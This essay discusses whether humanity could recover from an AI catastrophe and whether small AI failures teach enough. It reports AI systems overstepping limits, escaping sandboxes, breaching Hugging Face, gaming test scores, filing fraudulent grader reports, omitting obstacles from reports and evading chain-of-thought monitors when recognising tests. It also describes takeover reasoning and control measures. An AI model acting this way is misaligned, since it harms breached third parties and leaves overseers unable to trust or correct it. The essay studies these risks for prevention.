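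NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser slowly leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics and chemistry very well and had experience from earlier probes. But nobody had flown this probe before, and no test on Earth had reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity.

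France built the Maginot Line to stop Germany from winning a sudden victory before French troops were in position. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they thought would delay an invader for at least three days. In 1940 the Germans came through the forest faster than that, and France fell. French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers, but Yudkowsky counts the whole defence of the country as one attempt, because France could not rebuild the Maginot Line and start the war again.

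On this view, people can correct a superintelligence after switching it on only while the means of correction still work, as with the lander and its radio. A superintelligence might disable those means on purpose.

One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay defines a critical attempt as one that is likely to prevent further attempts. People could run thousands of experiments on weaker systems before the first critical attempt, and learn from all of them. Yudkowsky does not deny that such experiments can teach something, and the dispute is about whether people would learn enough from them.

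Several readers raised good objections to the essay. One is that its examples show that a project can fail despite great care, but not that controlling a superintelligence is as hard as those projects were. Another is that not every alignment failure would be critical, since people could still repair or replace a system that cheats on its tasks or does them badly. They would lose that chance only if a system tried to seize power or did irreversible damage some other way.

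A third reader asked whether the AI would also get just one attempt at a takeover. In a war, both sides may have only one chance, and one of them usually wins. But the two sides may not be in equal positions here, because people who defeated one hostile system would probably build others, and each could be another critical attempt.

The chance of surviving a long series of such attempts depends on how quickly people get better at them. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of ending in catastrophe, the second 1 in 3, the third 1 in 4, and so on. The chance of surviving n attempts is

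½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the risk of not surviving is 1 in 2 on the first attempt, 1 in 3 on the second, 1 in 4 on the third, and so on. The chance of surviving 99 attempts is only 1 in 100, even though each attempt is safer than the one before. If the risks fell faster, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 9 to 1 in 16 and so on, the chance of surviving would never drop below one half. So if people keep taking the risk, they have to reduce it quickly.

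### An opponent that can plan

Survivors of a plague face hunger, grief and perhaps further outbreaks, but the plague does not look for them. A germ that kills its hosts quickly may run out of people to infect. Villagers who cut themselves off may escape it, and the germ does not change in response to their plans to rebuild.

A hostile AI system could respond to what survivors did. It could search for isolated groups, which would raise r, the chance that a single cause kills every group. It could also pretend to have been defeated, wait for people to repair a power station and then take it over, or persuade one group of survivors that another was the real enemy. Recovery usually begins when the harm stops, but such a system might keep causing harm for as long as people tried to recover.

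The reasons an AI system might do this need not include hatred. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may end up with a goal that differs from the one they had in mind.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and impossible to achieve after being shut down. The system therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal is.
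3. AI systems may improve themselves until they are far more capable than people.
4. When people notice the problem and try to correct the system, it resists.
5. A system that is much better than people at planning and persuasion can foresee their attempts to regain control and defeat them.

Survivors who might regain control would be an obstacle to such a system. Every step of the argument is conditional, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject at least the third and fifth. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that catastrophe requires no malice, but add that not every capable AI system must seek power or resist correction.

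An AI system would also have weaknesses that a germ lacks. It runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and at present people supply all of these. People might be able to stop it by switching off its power. If it killed or alienated them too early, it might cause its own shutdown. To survive without people, it would need robots, mines, factories and power plants that could keep one another going.

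### Could AI kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, where Herman Kahn had once planned for the survivors of a nuclear war. Vermeer, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They considered three methods AI could use to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

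The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. If an AI system launched all of them, they would still be too few to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

Vermeer, like Rodriguez, thinks humanity could survive a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people. But his team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach some other way.

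To make the whole planet uninhabitable through climate change, an AI system would have to arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases without international monitors finding out. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. Some of these gases warm the Earth far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles.

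The team ruled out nuclear war as a means of extinction but found the other two possible, though immensely difficult, so it could not confirm its hypothesis. Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have it as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

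All four are necessary, and the chance that a system has them all is no higher than the chance that it has the least likely one. But they may not be independent, since a system skilful enough to run factories without people might also be good at persuading people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of warheads, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics more closely and fund AI safety research.

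The study usefully corrects the assumption that a clever machine could easily kill everybody, but it covers only three methods, all already known. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that campaigns on the subject, objects that nobody has explained why an advanced AI system would limit itself to these. One reader replied that the organization ought to describe at least one other method, which is fair, since an unspecified method is weak evidence. Yet three researchers' failure to think of a fourth method is also weak evidence about what a much more capable opponent could devise.

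### Would survivors be enough?

The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. If an AI system could take control of the world in a similar way, it would not have to kill everyone at once. It could kill them later, by any means and over any length of time, or let them live under its control.

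The comparison leaves out how the occupation ended. The Netherlands and France regained their independence within five years, largely because of armies from countries that Germany had not conquered, so they are further examples of recovery with outside help. If an AI system controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to help.

The example also makes conquest look easier than it might be for an AI system. Germany had hundreds of thousands of soldiers who could occupy Dutch towns and arrest people. An AI system would need robots or human collaborators to do the same, so it would face some of the obstacles Vermeer describes. The Observatory has shown that control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, but not that AI could gain control.

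People might also lose control without any conquest. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, organizations that used it would outcompete the rest and have less reason to consider what people wanted. This could happen even if each decision to hand over a task was sensible. Companies that earned their profits without human workers could also use the money to lobby for laws that suited them.

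Suppose that, over 50 years, AI systems have come to make the decisions that shape the future, few people understand them, and nobody can change the arrangement. Eight billion people are alive, harvests are good, and the factories are running, so nothing has been lost by the usual measures of recovery, such as population and output. Sienicki and Sienicki call this outcome permanent human disempowerment, which they define as humanity permanently losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. They count it separately from extinction and irreversible collapse, and they note that people might remain alive and prosperous.

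People's ability to reverse such a loss would depend on what influence they still had. They have often won power from rulers who ignored them, because those rulers needed their labour, taxes and obedience. Workers could strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government whose factories and armies ran on AI would have less to fear from either.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as disempowerment. People might keep the legal right to overrule an AI system, a realistic alternative to it, and institutions that could change the rules. As long as these worked, the loss would be recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because a company with poorly controlled AI would make costly mistakes. They also predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. But a company can control its AI well and still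 use it in ways that leave most other people without influence.

People can survive a harm without being able to recover from it. But gradual disempowerment is still a possibility rather than something that has been observed, and nobody has shown at what point the loss of power would become permanent. A society can also notice and resist a slow change more easily than a sudden attack.

### Planning for loss of control

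People could prepare in advance to regain control of AI systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that most research is about preventing a loss of control, and very little is about responding to one. He starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A response plan is useful only if regaining control is still possible.

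If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly drastic measures, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, cutting power to whole regions. If control has been lost through an accident, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems.

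Before restoring the network, people would have to stop the AI system and make sure that it could not start again, because it might have left dormant copies of itself on many devices. After an accident, however, they may only need to disable whatever let the AI agents interact.

Shutting down electricity or the internet to stop an AI system could itself be a disaster. A modern city without electricity soon runs short of clean water, medicine and food, and an internet shutdown could paralyse the companies that supply everyone else. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic damage from a shutdown in the most extreme cases, if the alternative is an existential catastrophe. Food reserves, spare power equipment and secure supplies of medicine would help people recover. They would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time, because fewer people would die from it. He adds that people's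 ability to survive a shutdown might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover.

Where recovery would be impossible, he proposes changing the conditions beforehand so that it would be possible but very expensive. Engineers could install switches at power plants that only a person can operate, and require cryptographic authorisation for robots. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not evade. People would still not be safe, because an AI system could persuade someone to press the switch or hand over the authorisation, but it would have to risk being caught.

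Gruetzemacher does not address how to detect or confirm a loss of control, although a deceptive system might make both very difficult. His circuit breakers also seem better suited to sudden accidents than to gradual disempowerment, though he groups the two together. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage. It is much harder to say how much influence people must lose before someone cuts off the AI systems they depend on, or who would still have the authority to do it.

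Recovery planning could help after misuse or an accident, and perhaps after a takeover attempt that had not yet succeeded. It can't help people if an AI system has already taken away their means of carrying out the plan. Most of its value against a superintelligence would come from work done in advance, which makes such planning closer to prevention.

### Which optimists need recovery

The objection that history shows recovery rather than prevention applies to only some of the reasons people give for optimism about AI.

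| Reason for optimism | Does it need harm to be recoverable? | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People can rebuild after almost anything | Yes | A catastrophe that leaves no survivors, or survivors without control |
| Developers will align AI before it becomes too powerful | No, except for failures along the way | Alignment methods that work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones |
| AI will change the world slowly | No, if people use the time to make it safe | Fast progress, or slow progress towards a permanent loss |
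| AI will never gain enough power to overrule people | No | AI systems that gain control of essential infrastructure, weapons or people |

Steve Fuller believes that no human error could annihilate humanity and that people would recover from anything less. The possibility of an AI takeover challenges this view even if RAND is right that killing everyone is very hard, because survivors might never regain control.

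Altman relies on alignment to prevent the gravest danger and on resilience to deal with what comes after. Others think people can achieve alignment itself through trial and error. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that people can still learn from failures that are not existential. These arguments require early failures to be recoverable. Someone who expects those failures to teach people how to avoid building a hostile superintelligence can accept that nobody could recover from one.

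Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to recover from some misuse and accidents, and they expect slow adoption and limited AI power to prevent the worst outcomes. A stronger objection to their main argument would question whether AI systems will stay as limited as they expect, rather than point out that extinction allows no recovery. Vermeer also relies partly on recovery. He thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, partly because an AI system would need all four capabilities at once, and partly because scattered survivors could revive the species. The second reason assumes that whatever had killed nearly everyone would then leave the survivors alone.

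## Whether small AI failures teach enough to prevent a large one

Nobody could learn afterwards from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. But people could learn beforehand from smaller failures with the same causes, as engineers learned from two Comet crashes how to make later airliners safer. This is the best reply to the objection that history shows only recovery, because it would let trial and error prevent a disaster the first time. The reply needs four things to be true:

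1. Small failures come before the large one.
2. They have the same causes as the large one would.
3. People notice them and explain them correctly.
4. People correct the causes before AI systems become capable enough to make the same failure irreversible.

Aviation had an easier version of the last condition, since aircraft did not become far more powerful while investigators were still studying a crash.

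### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI relies on iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what people learn from each one to make the next safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at nearly all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, people could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is why OpenAI at first held back its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and lessons from one should carry over to the next if the two are similar enough. *Our approach to AI safety*, an earlier statement, adds that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

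OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says some future systems may be too risky to release widely. It might test those systems only in controlled settings or give them only to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's account of its AI safety history, saying it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history*, 2025). That burden of proof may be reasonable when people can correct a failure, but if the failure is irreversible, such evidence would probably come too late.

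OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example of the method. The company let some staff use a new model that could work alone for long periods, and monitored what the model did. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it published them on a public website. None of OpenAI's existing tests had revealed this behaviour.

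OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at another company.

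### Christiano's case for learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with a second claim, which Christiano rejects, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He points out that researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures, and that they have standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI system, so they can tell how far they still have to go.

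Christiano also gives a reason to expect small failures first. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things. A system that hid its abilities while waiting to seize power would do badly in that training, and the training would change it. So people should see a slightly less capable system before anyone has one that can easily overpower humanity. He thinks AI systems will probably also speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and that people will be able to check the systems' ideas, since checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

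The argument about training is more convincing for abilities than for goals. A system could do excellent work in every test and still hide what it would do if it had more power. Christiano answers that researchers can also study this kind of deception in advance, and that once they have solved it they can study the other problems.

He thinks researchers may learn what they need from small failures, but he is much less hopeful that companies and governments will act on those lessons. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. People may not broadly agree about the danger until AI systems already pose a serious existential risk each year, and the period between weak and very strong systems may be short. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the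 COVID pandemic made him less confident.

A middle position on speed, from one contribution to the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, is that AI will improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. If that is right, people could learn a lot from many years of small failures and still be unprepared for the jump.

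### Why a warning shot may not work

A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss, caused by AI, that could prompt action to prevent a larger harm. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use one well. *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, compares AI companies with NASA after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable causes and change the design. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

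AI developers train their systems rather than designing each part. When a system misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering exactly what produced it. The British navy made a similar mistake when it replaced lemons with limes without knowing why lemons prevented scurvy. A remedy that nobody understands may stop working when conditions change, and more capable AI would be a large change.

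They also expect people to misread the warning. Any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to switch it off. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics, which would bring superintelligence closer. In *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, awestover argues that rivalry could have the same effect, because each company or country could treat a danger sign as proof that it must get powerful AI before anyone worse does.

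A long series of small warnings can also make people complacent. By August 2025, AI systems had lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought the public had mostly reacted with indifference. If each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, none of them seems newsworthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID. Experts had warned for years that a virus might escape from a laboratory, especially one where researchers deliberately make viruses more dangerous. Without claiming that COVID began that way, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest research, yet most of it continued.

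A minor AI disaster could help prevent a larger one by serving as a warning. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to invade. Similarly, a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government had already prepared for such a ban. Warnings like this are a poor substitute for foresight, since the lesson people draw from them depends on what they believed before.

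### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant the agents to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to communicate with one another and get online, then broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test, and most of them ran on an unreleased research model.

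The first sign had appeared two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents. Later that month, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a service failure on 4 July either didn't know about the messages or didn't see what they meant. They repaired the software, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to it.

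OpenAI then investigated the causes and identified four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Cheating had also become more common during the research model's training, which had rewarded it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, explains how this happens in a passage quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). If the program that scores a task doesn't detect the cheating, it gives the reward anyway, which makes the same cheating more likely next time.

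OpenAI also found that it had not used its chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests. These monitors are software that checks the reasoning many models write out before they act. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a separate analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organizations to study only 7 to 13 July. They could therefore say little about why nobody had acted on the signs in May, and knowing that would help most to prevent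 another failure.

This diagnosis was much better than Yudkowsky and Soares had led readers to expect, but it is still uncertain. OpenAI says only that rewarding the cheating may have contributed. Investigators of the Comet could confirm their explanation by breaking another cabin, but nobody has shown that removing these four patterns would make a model safe in new situations.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI isolated its tests more thoroughly, extended its monitoring and began training models to stop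 when a task is impossible. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems also broke into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

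### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its findings, an agent in a training run escaped its restricted environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI blamed a configuration error. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, and if the alert counted as severe, the run continued for about four times as long as OpenAI's new rule seems to allow.

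OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws, cut training off from the live internet and resumed it on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could also hide from its monitors. As with the test of the Comet cabin in a water tank, OpenAI was looking for failures where they would do little harm.

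The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses that OpenAI's tests missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

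OpenAI uses some AI models to grade the work of others, and Forlini reports that on 6 October one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. This is worrying because a grader's judgement can determine which behaviour gets rewarded in training. In an earlier incident, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the automated grader did not consistently flag this.

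In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

California had filed its lawsuit the day before. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the company had made only 27 such incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that the figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. OpenAI has also started to let outside researchers study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. However, Inc. Russia (2026) reports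 that one group, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

### Whether the lessons lasted

| Event in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the long-running model, before July | Its tests missed what a persistent model does over a long task | New tests; monitoring of whole sessions | The July breach, in tests with weaker safeguards |
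| Service failure, 4 July | Agents had gained access they shouldn't have | Repaired the software | Agents were communicating again by 8 July |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Training had rewarded cheating; monitoring had gaps | Two-week pause; more isolation and monitoring | Another escape on 20 September |
| Escape of 20 September | A configuration error gave an agent internet access | 11-day pause; no live internet in training | A grader attempted fraud on 6 October |
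| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Held the model back | GPT-6.2 Astra omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had |

An optimist can say that the institutions reacted seriously before anyone suffered grave harm. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. OpenAI still stopped training twice and withheld a model, despite competing fiercely with Anthropic for customers. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a state government has taken it to court.

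A pessimist can say that the failures recurred within weeks. OpenAI knew the signs in May, understood the causes by August and had another escape in September. Most of the 19 incidents it had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June, and it did not discover or disclose them until months later. The largest AI companies have signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is not binding.

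Both accounts are accurate, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A long list of incidents from May and June can't show that the changes made in August failed, and OpenAI may have found those incidents only because it had begun to look. The escape of 20 September is a fairer test of the changes. By California's own account, OpenAI noticed it within minutes, whereas in July it had taken about eight weeks from the first signs of internet access. The damage also seems to have been much smaller. OpenAI had become better at noticing a failure than at preventing one, and was still slow to stop it.

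Response had improved more than prevention, in the terms used by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Better response is valuable when an agent is consulting a chatbot, but it would be of little use against a system that could do something irreversible in two hours.

Correction was also slow compared with development. Three months passed between the first forbidden internet access and OpenAI's published explanation, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after that. If the capability of AI doubles every d months on some measure, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

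2^(L/d)

If AI capability doubled every six months and people took three months to understand a failure, the newest systems would by then be about 41% more capable than the ones that failed. A remedy may still work on the newer systems, but people have to check that it does. A pause in development gives them time to check, but it helps only if competitors don't use that time to overtake the developers who paused.

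It is less clear how closely the breach resembles the catastrophe critics fear. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which fits the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources. Other agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. None of this shows that the agents wanted to escape human control permanently, and the simplest explanation is that they were trying to pass a test, so people can draw different lessons from the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, as described by CyberScoop (2026), it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If companies learn only the lesson about security, they will build stronger barriers around systems that still have reasons to get past them.

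### Systems that behave differently when tested

People can learn from a small failure only if they can see it. An AI system that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested would hide the failures that matter most.

A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous flaw. In each test, a flawed model that doesn't recognise the test has an even chance of revealing the flaw, while one that does recognise it always behaves well. A sound model passes every test. If s is the chance that a flawed model passes one test, and the tests are independent, the chance that a model is flawed after passing five is

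0.2 × s⁵ / (0.2 × s⁵ + 0.8)

| How often a flawed model recognises a test | Chance that it passes one test | Chance that a model is flawed after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0.8% |
| Nine times in ten | 95% | 16% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

In the last case, the five tests have taught people nothing, although the results look exactly as good as in the first.

Correcting small failures can make later ones harder to detect. When a test reveals bad behaviour, developers can retrain the model until it passes. It may pass because the flaw has gone, or because the model has learned to avoid detection, which awestover compares to training an AI until the light on a danger detector goes out. In the second case, the failures people see would come mainly from systems too weak to hide them, and engineers would learn much less about the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

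There are early signs of this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI had made these monitors one of its main safeguards after the July breach. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. thezvi takes the similar results as a sign of losing ground, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models improve.

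A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it. thezvi himself thinks that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they watch both a model's reasoning and its actions. The agents that behaved badly in July did so during a test. When OpenAI repeated that test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. So a model can look either much more dangerous or much safer in a test than in ordinary use.

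Researchers can look for concealment directly. Apollo Research plans to search OpenAI's models for attempts to hide unwanted behaviour, and Christiano's proposal to study deception in weaker systems could help if stronger ones deceive in similar ways. Developers can also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in everyday use. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model through everyday use, probably because its tests had been too short to reveal them rather than because the model was hiding anything. Developers can safely learn from such failures in everyday use only while the failures are still small enough to correct.
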